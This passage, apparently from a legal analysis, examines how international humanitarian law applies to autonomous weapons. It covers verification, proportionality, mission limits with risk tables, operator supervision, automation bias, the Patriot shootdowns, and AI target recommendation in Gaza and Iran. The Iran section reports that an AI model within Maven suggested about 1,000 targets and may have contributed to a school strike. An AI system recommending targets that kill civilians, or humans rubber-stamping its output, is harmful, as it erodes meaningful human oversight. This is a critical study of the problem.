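How long such an assessment stays valid depends on the place. According to Boulanin and colleagues, most states that have addressed the point think the assessment must be made closer to the time of the strike when the surroundings change quickly or civilians are likely to be present. An assessment of an empty stretch of sea may hold for days, while one of a village road may be wrong by the afternoon because children are walking home from school.

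### Verifying a target that nobody has found yet

The duty of verification in Article 57(2)(a)(i) concerns "the objectives to be attacked". *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) examines what this means when the weapon picks the objective after launch.

In a planned NATO operation, as Sari describes it, intelligence staff find possible targets and build a file on each. Others check the quality of the intelligence, and lawyers advise on whether the target is lawful. A commander then approves a list. Just before the attack, the crew must still make a "positive identification", confirming with reasonable certainty that what they are about to strike is the target on the list. Urgent targets go through the same sequence of checks in much less time.

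Sari divides the legal duty of verification into four parts:

1. gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings;
2. assessing how reliable that information is;
3. deciding whether the target is a military objective in law;
4. confirming that the particular person or object about to be struck is the one the other steps concern, which Sari calls individuation.

Sari's argument depends on the need to identify individual targets. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry. Sari finds support in the treaty's wording, in a 1958 draft that required attackers to make sure that objectives were "duly identified", and in military manuals and court judgments. When the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal tried Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible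 intelligence about the specific targets and found none. They did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls as a defence.

If the weapon will select the target, nobody can finish verifying it at activation, because there is no particular object to confirm yet. Sari concludes that the duty to verify continues after launch and that the weapon does part of the verification.

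How targeting decisions are divided between people and the weapon depends on the weapon. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, flies to a set area, searches for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile air-defence radars and dives onto a match. It breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. People have already decided that such radars are military objectives and set how close a match must be, and the Harpy then selects a particular radar. Because the signal it searches for defines the target, little can go wrong between those decisions and the selection.

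Sari's other example is modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with software that recognises targets from camera images. In normal use, a pilot assigns each bomb a target. Sari imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks those it finds and tracks one until impact. Much more can go wrong here, because the software relies on learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, and it must keep tracking the right vehicle after detecting it. If the software also adjusts its own target profiles, it starts to change the legal category that people approved.

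Sari applies the same reasoning to other precautions. Nobody can compare civilian harm with military advantage, or choose the least dangerous of several targets, before knowing what the targets are. Sari therefore holds that the proportionality rule applies only after activation, when the weapon has chosen a target. In Sari's view, planners have three ways to comply. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person who makes the assessment, which slows the attack. It can make the assessment itself, which Sari thinks current systems cannot do well enough. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it much less useful and will not prevent all damage to civilian property.

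The ICRC maintains that people may not delegate the legal determination to a machine. Sari replies that people cannot confirm an unknown target before launch, so if they had to do all the verifying, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. Neither the ICRC nor most states believe that all autonomous weapons are unlawful. If some are lawful, Sari argues, machines must be allowed to do some of the verifying.

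The ICRC has a better answer than Sari allows, because it lets machines carry out technical tasks and leaves people to judge whether the machine's processing is good enough. The duty also requires only what is feasible, as Sari stresses. A commander who classes enemy radars as targets, confines the search to places where nothing else will match the target profile and has good test results may have done everything feasible, provided there was no practical way for a person to check the target before the strike. Sari is right, though, that something must connect this general judgement to the object struck. If the weapon makes that connection badly, a careful commander should have known it from the tests.

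Sari's claim about proportionality is harder to accept. Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires people to refrain from *deciding to launch* an attack that may be expected to cause excessive harm, and the last such decision a person must make with an autonomous weapon is to activate it. A commander who can form only a vague expectation of the harm at that point should narrow the mission until a more precise one is possible. A weapon like the Harpy cannot sense the people beside a radar, so without another source of information none of Sari's three methods will work after launch, and the commander has to deal with the danger to bystanders beforehand. For such weapons, Sari's theory leads to much the same plan as the ICRC's.

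### Whether an autonomous weapon is the right means

The commander should first consider alternatives to an autonomous weapon. For example, a surveillance drone might find a radar, so that a person could examine the pictures and fire a guided missile at it. The people behind the attack would then know the target before firing. Under the draft text that the chair of the Geneva expert group circulated in June 2026, which Sari quotes, a system does not count as autonomous when those people determine "the specific target or group of targets".

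Sari thinks the law requires human verification where it is feasible and more reliable than the machine's, all other things being equal. Often they are not equal, as when a radar crew transmits for two minutes and may drive away before anyone has studied the picture. Sari would allow the machine to do all the verifying if human involvement would destroy the military advantage, the machine is reliable enough, and the benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. A commander who relies on this exception should be able to explain why the drone would have failed that night and why the attack could not wait until the next day.

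As the ICRC insists, technical safeguards do not by themselves satisfy the duty of precaution. For example, a timer that disables a munition after two hours does not protect a family that drives past in the first hour. The attacker must also keep collecting and analysing information until the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. The commander may have to use a slower or non-autonomous weapon instead if it would let a person intervene before the strike or leave time for a warning.

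The comparison can also favour autonomy. The United States gives the example of an army that wants to stop enemy forces from entering an area. The army could lay a marked and monitored minefield or shell the approaches, but an autonomous system that targeted only enemy forces might endanger fewer civilians. If so, using it might be a precaution the army should take. The same would be true tonight if the only other way to silence the radars were to shell every farmyard that might hide one. This holds only if the system is more discriminating in that place, so the commander needs test results to support that claim.

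Those results must come from the same kind of use as the planned attack. The United States warns of unanticipated problems when an army uses a weapon in ways its developers and testers did not contemplate, and switching from striking a known target to searching for unknown ones is one such case. Sometimes changing a setting is enough to make that switch. Sari reports that, according to the makers of the SPICE-250, users' policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find its assigned target, and a later version might select a second target automatically. A commander who turned on such a function would legally be choosing a different weapon, even though the hardware had not changed.

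### Radars, trucks and people

Military radars, tanks, fighter jets and warships are military objectives by nature. They are the easiest targets for an autonomous weapon because their role hardly changes between activation and strike and few civilian objects resemble them. They still need some checking, because every target must offer a definite military advantage at the time, and a radar that the attacker's own troops have just captured will produce the same sensor readings as it did before.

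To target a truck or a hotel, the commander would have to know how the enemy will be using it at the moment of the strike. Sari cites the British military manual's example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere. Objects that qualify as military objectives by purpose are even harder to assess, as the ICRC points out, because their status depends on what the enemy intends to do. Under the Protocol, an object normally used for civilian purposes is also presumed, in case of doubt, not to be in use for military action. Software that detects only a truck's shape provides no evidence to rebut that presumption.

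Some states treat a place as the target. The United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) would allow autonomous weapons in "areas that constitute military objectives". A mountain pass can be such an area if holding it brings a definite advantage, but a shepherd who crosses it remains a civilian. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that location alone is enough to identify a target. Case law supports this doubt. In the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the defence tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. The judges, whose ruling Sari discusses, insisted on distinguishing civilians from combatants case by case.

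People are the hardest targets to profile because their legal status can change within seconds and depends on what they intend. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, wave incoherently in pain or crawl towards the enemy's lines for treatment, and the ICRC doubts that any general profile could cover all these cases. According to Boulanin and colleagues, some states would use height, age or gait to help tell fighters from civilians. But Sari notes that, under the American military's manual, being a male of military age is not enough to make someone a target.

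The danger grows when many weapons are used together. A swarm that cannot recognise surrender or injury may go on striking soldiers who are already out of the fight. The ICRC thinks this could breach the ban on denial of quarter, which means fighting so that there are no survivors. Existing law does not expressly prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. But a commander who used one would need good reason to expect that nobody wounded, surrendering or civilian would match its target profile during the mission, and the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which that risk would not be significant.

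### Area, duration and number of strikes

The United States says that an estimate of civilian harm should reflect how many civilians will be in the area during the mission, how well the weapon selects its targets, what danger civilians face when it strikes real military objectives, how many such objectives there are, and how effective any precautions will be. The first two factors alone show what limits on a mission can achieve.

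Suppose five civilian vehicles enter the search area every hour. The munitions share the search, so that one of them examines each vehicle once, and each examination has a 1% chance of leading to a wrong strike, according to the army's tests. If *p* is that chance and *n* the number of vehicles, the chance of at least one wrong strike is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each vehicle the munitions examine carries an independent 1% chance of error, examining 40 vehicles over eight hours gives about a 33% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Over one hour they examine five vehicles, and the chance falls to about 5%.

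The commander can also shrink the search area. If four out of every five vehicles use the main road, excluding it reduces traffic in the area from five vehicles an hour to one.

| Limits on the mission | Civilian vehicles examined | Chance of a wrong strike at a 1% error rate | At a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area, 8 hours | 40 | 33% | 87% |
| Whole area, 1 hour | 5 | 5% | 23% |
| Without the main road, 8 hours | 8 | 8% | 34% |
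| Without the main road, 1 hour | 1 | 1% | 5% |

A commander using the poorer software needs both limits to get the risk as low as it would be with the better software and only the time limit.

Limiting the number of strikes prevents repeated errors, but it makes a first error less likely only if a radar appears. At a 5% error rate, eight hours over the whole area without a limit produce two wrong strikes on average, and the chance of two or more is about 60%. If the commander allows only one strike and no radar appears, the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle is still 87%, but the munitions cannot hit a second. If they find and strike a radar after an hour, that strike ends the mission, and the chance that they hit a civilian vehicle first is only 23%.

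A shorter mission is also less likely to find a radar. If a radar is equally likely to appear at any time during the eight hours, a one-hour mission has only a one-in-eight chance of finding it. The commander could fly eight one-hour missions, but together they carry the same 33% risk as one eight-hour mission. A short limit makes the attack safer if someone checks the area again between missions and launches only when the road is quiet or there is fresh evidence of a radar nearby.

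The calculation also depends on its assumptions. If a market brings 20 vehicles in one hour, the chance of a wrong strike that hour is 18% even at the 1% error rate. If the munitions look at each vehicle six times, and each look carries an independent 1% risk, the chance of a wrong strike over eight hours rises from 33% to 91%. The commander therefore has to know whether the testers measured errors per vehicle or per look. Errors may also cluster. If the software always mistakes one kind of crane lorry for a radar, a convoy of ten such lorries could trigger ten strikes.

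### What the percentages mean in law

International humanitarian law sets no maximum for any of these figures, and they would serve different purposes under the two main approaches.

The United States factors how well the weapon selects targets into the expected civilian harm, which the commander weighs against the military advantage. A 33% risk might therefore be acceptable for a radar that protects the enemy's whole front but excessive for one that protects a fuel store. The ICRC would first ask whether the commander should have expected civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. If so, the attack is indiscriminate, and no military advantage can make it lawful. An 87% chance of such strikes surely meets this test and a 1% chance probably does not, but the ICRC does not specify a threshold.

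The difference is smaller in practice because the United States also requires weapons to be reliable enough to direct force at military objectives. But the ICRC's order of questions is better. If a weapon mistakes a bus for a radar, it aims at the bus, so calling the passengers' deaths incidental to an attack on something else is strained.

Sari collects states' views on how sure an attacker must be that an individual target is lawful. Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", while the United Kingdom gives the target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. Sari thinks the required certainty should vary with the military advantage and the harm a mistake would do.

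Although these standards concern single targets, commanders can use them to identify a bad plan. Suppose the munitions will find and strike two radars during the eight hours. At a 1% error rate, they will also make 0.4 wrong strikes on average, so about five strikes in six will be correct. At a 5% error rate, they will make two wrong strikes on average, so only about half will be correct, which falls short even of Norway's standard. If there are no radars in the district, every strike will be wrong.

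The United States accepts that commanders must take further feasible precautions even when the expected harm is not excessive. If a drone could watch the road and cut a 5% risk to 1% with little military disadvantage, the commander should send it. The commander also should not divide one operation into eight missions and justify each as a separate 5% risk, because the duty of constant care covers the whole operation, where the combined risk is about a third.

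### Warning civilians

The United States includes warnings to civilian aircraft and notices to mariners among feasible precautions. Such warnings and notices suit defensive systems at sea and around bases because they tell the enemy little it does not already know.

A warning is harder to give before a search for mobile radars, since it may prompt the crews to switch them off and hide. But the commander does not have to reveal the weapon, the hour or the target. A broadcast telling drivers throughout the region to stay off minor roads after dark might protect many of them without revealing the attack. If it cut traffic from five vehicles an hour to one, then at the 1% error rate the chance of a wrong strike over eight hours would fall from 33% to 8%.

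The commander should not count on this reduction without evidence. People may have no radio or may need to reach a hospital, and those who stay on the road keep their full protection.

### Who may activate the weapon

In ordinary operations against urgent targets, as Sari explains, a commander with "target engagement authority" approves the attack on each specific target. With an autonomous weapon, one approval at activation may have to cover every strike that follows. Armed forces already require senior officers to approve attacks with higher expected civilian casualties. For autonomous weapons, they should base the required rank on the worst strike the plan allows. Otherwise, a junior officer could approve a search that might lead to an attack that officer could not approve directly, such as one beside a block of flats.

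The person who approves the mission needs to know both the weapon's error rate and the district where it will be used. If the weapons officer understands the software and the intelligence officer knows the roads, one of them must brief the other, or both must brief the commander. The United States recommends that the relevant authorities certify operators as trained on the weapon. The June 2026 draft from Geneva would require a responsible chain of command, "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari says this could mean that a person must make the whole assessment or merely that a person must answer for it. Naming one officer who has considered and approved the plan largely satisfies either reading.

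Approval should also expire. Suppose the commander approves a launch at midnight, when the roads are nearly empty, and fog delays it until six. By then farm workers are driving to the fields, and the estimate of five vehicles an hour no longer holds. The operator should have to request approval again, and should have authority to hold the launch if something unexpected appears, such as a line of buses leaving the town.

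### Planning failures and how they show in the record

Planning can go wrong at each of these decisions. Some failures produce a clear contradiction between two documents, and others leave a decision without a stated reason.

| Planning failure | What an investigator would find |
|---|---|
| Nobody considered another weapon | The order names the munition without a comparison, while the flight schedule shows a surveillance drone free that night |
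| The target profile also matched civilian objects | The data sheet lists crane lorries as a known source of error, and the intelligence summary mentions a quarry that uses them |
| Nobody asked what else could trigger a strike | The planning file describes the radars in detail but contains no test results and no survey of civilian traffic |
| The commander used the weapon in untested conditions | The tests took place in daylight, and the launch log shows an activation at two in the morning |
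| The intelligence was out of date | The last traffic count is three weeks old and predates the arrival of displaced families |
| The limits were wider than the mission needed | The search area and flight time equal the weapon's maximum, and nobody recorded why |
| One approval covered several missions | The log shows four activations after a single authorisation for one hour |
| A technical safeguard took the place of planning | The only precaution listed is the self-destruct timer |

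None of these entries proves a breach by itself. The drone may have been free because its radio link was jammed, and a commander under fire may have had no time to write down reasons. Legally, the decision is judged on the information reasonably available at the time, so a dated note of what the commander knew can be used to defend the decision as well as to challenge it.

Automatic logs can fill some of the gaps. The United States suggests that weapons could record their own operation and flag unusual uses for review. A log could show, for instance, that the munitions searched for eight hours under a one-hour approval. The planning staff would still have to record whether anyone had asked about the quarry, because the log could not show that.

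## Supervising the weapon and stopping an attack

In the radar example, the commander has approved the mission, and an operator has launched the munitions and is watching them on a screen. Under Article 57(2)(b), the attackers must still cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. They would cancel it if the "enemy radar" turned out to belong to an airport. If a bus stopped beside a real radar, the operator could suspend the attack by keeping the munition circling until the bus had gone.

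### When an error "becomes apparent"

The article does not specify to whom the error must become apparent. On a narrow reading, the duty arises only when someone who can stop the attack learns of the error. An army could then avoid the duty by keeping the operator uninformed, for example by leaving the operator's screen switched off.

The ICRC's account of precautions rules this out, because attackers must keep gathering information during the attack wherever feasible. This reading is better because the duty of constant care covers the whole operation. An operator who could have seen the bus but had left the console cannot argue that nothing became apparent. If the munition carries no camera and no other aircraft is available, the operator may have no feasible way to do more, and the lawfulness of the strike then depends on the planning.

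"Apparent" suggests more than a vague suspicion. But a short suspension usually hinders the attacker less than a cancellation, so it makes sense to suspend on weaker evidence. An operator who sees a long shape near the radar does not need to be sure it is a bus before making the munition circle again.

### What the operator needs

To fulfil the duty, an operator needs information, time, authority and a working means of stopping the weapon. The information must include something besides the weapon's own conclusion, such as a live picture or a report from another unit. The operator needs enough time both to notice a problem and to react to it.

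The order to launch should also give the operator authority to abort. An operator who has to phone a superior first may lose the few seconds left to stop the attack, and one who expects a reprimand for every unnecessary abort will hesitate. Orders can deal with both problems by letting the operator abort alone and requiring a superior's approval only to resume.

How the unit can stop the weapon depends on what the designers built in, but the unit still has to check that the mechanism works. It can do this by sending a test signal before launch and at intervals during the flight. The munition should also acknowledge an abort command, because an operator who gets no reply cannot tell whether to try again or to warn the people in danger.

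### Lost links and weapons faster than people

Boulanin and colleagues note that autonomous weapons can work where communications have failed and can react faster than people. Armies value both features, but both make supervision harder.

Suppose the operator loses contact with one of six munitions and then learns that a convoy of buses has entered the district. The operator can recall the other five and must do so if the convoy makes their strikes unlawful. The operator's unit may be able to restore contact with the sixth through a relay aircraft, or to warn the drivers. Another unit might be able to shoot the munition down. On the British reading, the duty to cancel binds anyone with the authority and practical possibility to stop the attack, so it may pass to the other unit when the operator can no longer act.

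If none of this is possible, nobody can fulfil the duty for the sixth munition, and the outcome depends on the lost-link instructions the commander gave it before launch. If those instructions let it continue, the commander must have judged beforehand that the mission would be lawful without supervision.

When a ship's missile-defence gun fires within seconds, its crew may have no time to veto a shot. They can still switch off automatic mode, but they must do so before the gun selects a target, so they have to watch for changes in the situation. An airliner flying at 800 kilometres an hour takes three minutes to cover 40 kilometres. A crew that sees it stray towards the ship from that distance has time to suspend automatic fire, even though nobody could stop the gun once it began to engage.

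### Twenty weapons and one operator

An operator who supervises many weapons may also not have time to check every target. Suppose one operator watches 20 munitions, and each proposes a target every five minutes on average. Together they propose 240 targets an hour. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, the operator can check at most 120 an hour, or half the targets proposed.

Halving the number of munitions does not solve the problem. Ten munitions would propose a target every 30 seconds on average, but at irregular intervals. Whenever two proposals arrived together, the second would have to wait, and the operator would never have the spare time to catch up. If *s* is the length of a check and *ρ* is the share of the operator's time that checks take up, the average wait before a check begins is

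*ρs* / (2(1 − *ρ*))

This standard formula assumes that proposals arrive at random and that every check takes equally long.

| Munitions per operator | Average time between proposals | Share of time needed for checks | Average wait before a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 seconds | 200% | Half the proposals go unchecked |
| 10 | 30 seconds | 100% | The queue keeps growing |
| 8 | 37.5 seconds | 80% | 60 seconds |
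| 5 | 60 seconds | 50% | 15 seconds |

The design determines what happens to an unchecked proposal. If the munition must wait for approval, it may lose the target, and the operator will feel pressure to spend 15 seconds on each check instead of 30. If it strikes unless the operator objects, half the strikes go ahead without a check. Under the first design, an operator who approves proposals unread to clear the queue also lets strikes go ahead without a check, but the log will still show a human approval for every strike.

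The commander can give operators enough time to check each target by assigning fewer munitions to each operator, adding operators or choosing a stricter recognition threshold so that the munitions propose fewer targets. The commander can then check the approval times in the logs to see whether this works. If a proper check takes 30 seconds and the typical approval took 10, the operator was not checking properly.

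### Experiments on automation bias

Even an operator with enough time may defer to the machine. This automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice they should trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

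An earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice and could then change their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most.

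In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of the 529 cadets they invited, 236 completed it. The researchers compared these cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Each participant had ten or seven seconds to classify each of ten aircraft by the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. The advice came from a supposed algorithm or human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Whether the advice was right varied at random.

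The main analysis used the easier tasks, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages understate how often participants followed wrong advice, because they include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

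They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is doubtful. With 236 cadets, five easier tasks each and algorithmic advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with such advice, and the analysis contains 516. It therefore seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, and cadets who rightly kept that answer may have counted as rejecting the advice.

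The cadets changed their answers about as often for an algorithm as for a human analyst. They changed them nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). That is sensible if the description is true, but a brochure that exaggerates a weapon's testing could make operators less careful.

The results suggest that military education may help, but they do not prove that it explains the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets volunteered, were better at the task from the start, and took part three years after the public did. No lives depended on the answers. The experiment also did not test whether people notice an error without being prompted, which an operator must do when a weapon will strike unless someone objects.

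These rates still allow a rough comparison. In the example of the 20 munitions, reducing the operator's workload would prevent far more wrong strikes than replacing an average member of the public with a cadet. Suppose 5% of the munitions' proposals are wrong and each strike goes ahead unless the operator objects. Of 12 wrong proposals an hour, the operator checks six and misses about 0.5 at the cadets' rate or 1.1 at the public's. The other six go ahead unchecked, for a total of about 6.5 or 7.1 wrong strikes an hour. With eight munitions and enough time to check every proposal, the operator would miss about 0.4 or 0.9 of the 4.8 wrong proposals an hour.

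Operators still need to pay attention when the software improves, because a long run of correct proposals leaves them poorly prepared for a wrong one. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, in which the most effective designs made users verify the output independently. Explanations that were simplistic or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. For the radar munition, these findings favour asking operators to describe what they see beside the target before showing them the software's score.

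### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. The dead were military aircrew, so the shootdowns did not breach the duty to spare civilians, but a crew could mistake an airliner for a missile in the same way.

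Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank. In the first shootdown, the crew launched the missile themselves, so the weapon did not act alone. The incident is evidence of what can happen when people must decide whether to accept a machine's classification.

A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radars. The Patriot crew's display showed it coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply, and fired, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, which found that the crew had about one minute to decide.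 Had they waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The second shootdown, on 2 April, involved more people. As The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts, one battery mistook an American F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre. The command centre and then a second battery made the same mistake. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

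Three independent checkers who each miss one error in ten would together miss only one in a thousand. But if the second and third trust the first, the three will still miss one in ten. Adding people to the chain helps only if they have different information or are willing to question what they hear.

The inquiries grouped their findings by subject, but most of the causes can be traced to designers, commanders or operators who could have prevented them. Here, "designers" includes the people who built the aircraft's equipment, and "commanders" includes those who wrote the rules and ran the training.

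| Cause | Aircraft | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were far broader than the Iraqi threat | Tornado | Designer |
| Tests had revealed classification errors, but upgrades did not fully correct them and crews did not learn of them | Both | Designer and commander |
| The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment failed, probably without any warning in the cockpit | Tornado | Designer |
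| The rules for self-defence did not prevent crews from firing at a friendly aircraft | Tornado | Commander |
| Training taught crews to fire early and trust the system | Both | Commander |
| The battery operated without its own communications equipment and lacked one set of identification codes | Tornado | Commander |
| Flight procedures did not take account of the Patriot positions | Tornado | Commander |
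| Two batteries and a command centre reinforced one another's mistake | F/A-18 | Operator and commander |
| Soldiers violated standard launch procedures | F/A-18 | Operator |

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) is the source for the findings on hidden test results and training. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns for the Army and treated them together. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported the violation of launch procedures but said the official summary gave no details, so it is impossible to judge how much the violation mattered.

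The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado complied with the rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the US inquiry found no negligence on their part. They had the authority to hold their fire, and they had a minute, twice as long as the check in the example above, but they lacked information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air traffic picture.

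Training had also left crews less able to use the information they had. The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that Patriot officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic. The Army's board of inquiry, quoted by Hawley, called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

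When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a warning of an enemy missile also deserves more doubt than the software's general accuracy suggests. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 allied flights during the 30-day campaign but only nine enemy ballistic missiles engaged by Patriots. The batteries shot down two of their own side's aircraft. That was roughly one for every 20,000 flights, but it was two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18%.

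The Defense Science Board concluded that largely automatic operation might suit a heavy missile attack but suited these conditions poorly. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. This advice is sound only if operators get all three supports, because the crews of 2003 already had the final say.

As recently as December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for a cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

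### Machine-recommended targets in Gaza and Iran

The best-known recent cases of rapid approval, in Gaza and Iran, involved decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons. The software recommended targets to people. These cases don't show how a weapon behaves on its own, but they are relevant to how useful human approval is as a safeguard.

In Gaza, the Israeli military used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early press reports said operators had only seconds to decide on Lavender's recommendations. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by The Washington Post, think this was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

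The dispute over how many seconds each check took remains important, but the alternative account would not show that the approvals were careful. If commanders accept a low level of confidence, more civilians will appear on the list, and the people checking names will have more errors to catch. A longer check helps only if those people have evidence that the software did not use, or authority to reject a name that meets the commanders' standard.

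In the war on Iran, the United States used Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and suggested which units should strike and how. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude worked within Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

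If 1,000 suggestions were spread evenly over 24 hours, one would arrive every 86 seconds. Reviewing each for half an hour would take one team 500 hours, so about 21 teams would have to work around the clock. These figures show how much staff a serious check would require, but they do not prove that anyone rushed, because the number of reviewers is not public and some of the sites may have passed earlier reviews. Kahn and colleagues describe pressure toward smaller staffs. Before 2026, an American corps used Maven with 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Many of those 2,000 would not have been checking targets, but a smaller staff has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

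On that first day, 28 February 2026, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, many of them young children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission later counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime.

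The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a wall separated them by 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. The school had its own website. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but investigators found the analyst's note had been missed because the military's systems were not connected.

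Accounts conflict over the software's part in the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relied on sources who blamed people. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, reports that Bloomberg's sources in the Pentagon's inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October. That month David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a human had made the final decision.

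Petraeus may well be right, but the approval still may not have been a real check. Semafor explains that an outdated file would have given reviewers little reason to question the site's military status unless they also compared old and new satellite images. A reviewer could have studied the old record for an hour and still approved the strike. If these reports are correct, the failure was mainly in the duty to verify the target before launch, because the people who could have stopped the attack may never have seen any sign of the error.

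By September, US Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Such software could have helped at Minab by comparing the military record with recent images or the school's website. If it only checks the target against the database that supplied it, it will repeat that database's errors more quickly.

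## Establishing who answers when precautions fail

Suppose three of the loitering munitions in the radar example strike three civilian crane lorries in one night and kill eleven people. People at every level had made mistakes:

- An engineer at the company had changed the target profile a few weeks earlier, so that the munitions would recognise radars mounted on trucks. A test showed that the new version also matched crane lorries, but the engineer left this out of the release note.
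- Officials at the defence ministry installed the update without repeating the trials or the legal review.
- The commander approved a night mission, although the data sheet stated that nobody had tested the munitions at night and the intelligence summary mentioned a quarry that used crane lorries.
- The operator heard over the radio at 2.10 that the first strike had hit a civilian lorry, but recalled the other munitions only at 2.30, after two more strikes.

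The state may be responsible for these deaths even if no court convicts anyone. Criminal courts can punish only a narrower set of wrongs, and their verdicts usually depend on what each defendant knew and accepted.

### Preserving the evidence

States bound by the Geneva Conventions must search for anyone who may have committed a grave breach (one of the most serious violations) and either prosecute them or hand them over to a state that will. They must also suppress all other violations, for example through discipline or new orders. The treaties do not specify how to investigate, and Just Security's *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law* explains that states had no detailed, agreed standard. In September 2019 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy published guidelines to fill this gap. *Investigating LOAC violations* (2019), a post on a military-justice blog,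 notes that the guidelines are not binding and that they cover lesser violations as well as war crimes. The wider coverage matters because a failure of precaution is usually a lesser violation.

*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) describes several kinds of internal inquiry. Some armed forces routinely assess the results of every strike. Safety investigations look for technical faults, administrative investigations establish the facts more broadly, and criminal investigations follow when there is reason to suspect a war crime. Bo and colleagues think administrative investigations deserve more attention, because the harm done by an autonomous weapon may come from many connected failures rather than one person's crime.

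In the lorry case, the investigators should first stop anyone from overwriting the evidence. The company might send out a corrected version the next morning and erase the faulty one. They need to secure:

- the logs and sensor recordings of every munition launched that night, including those that returned
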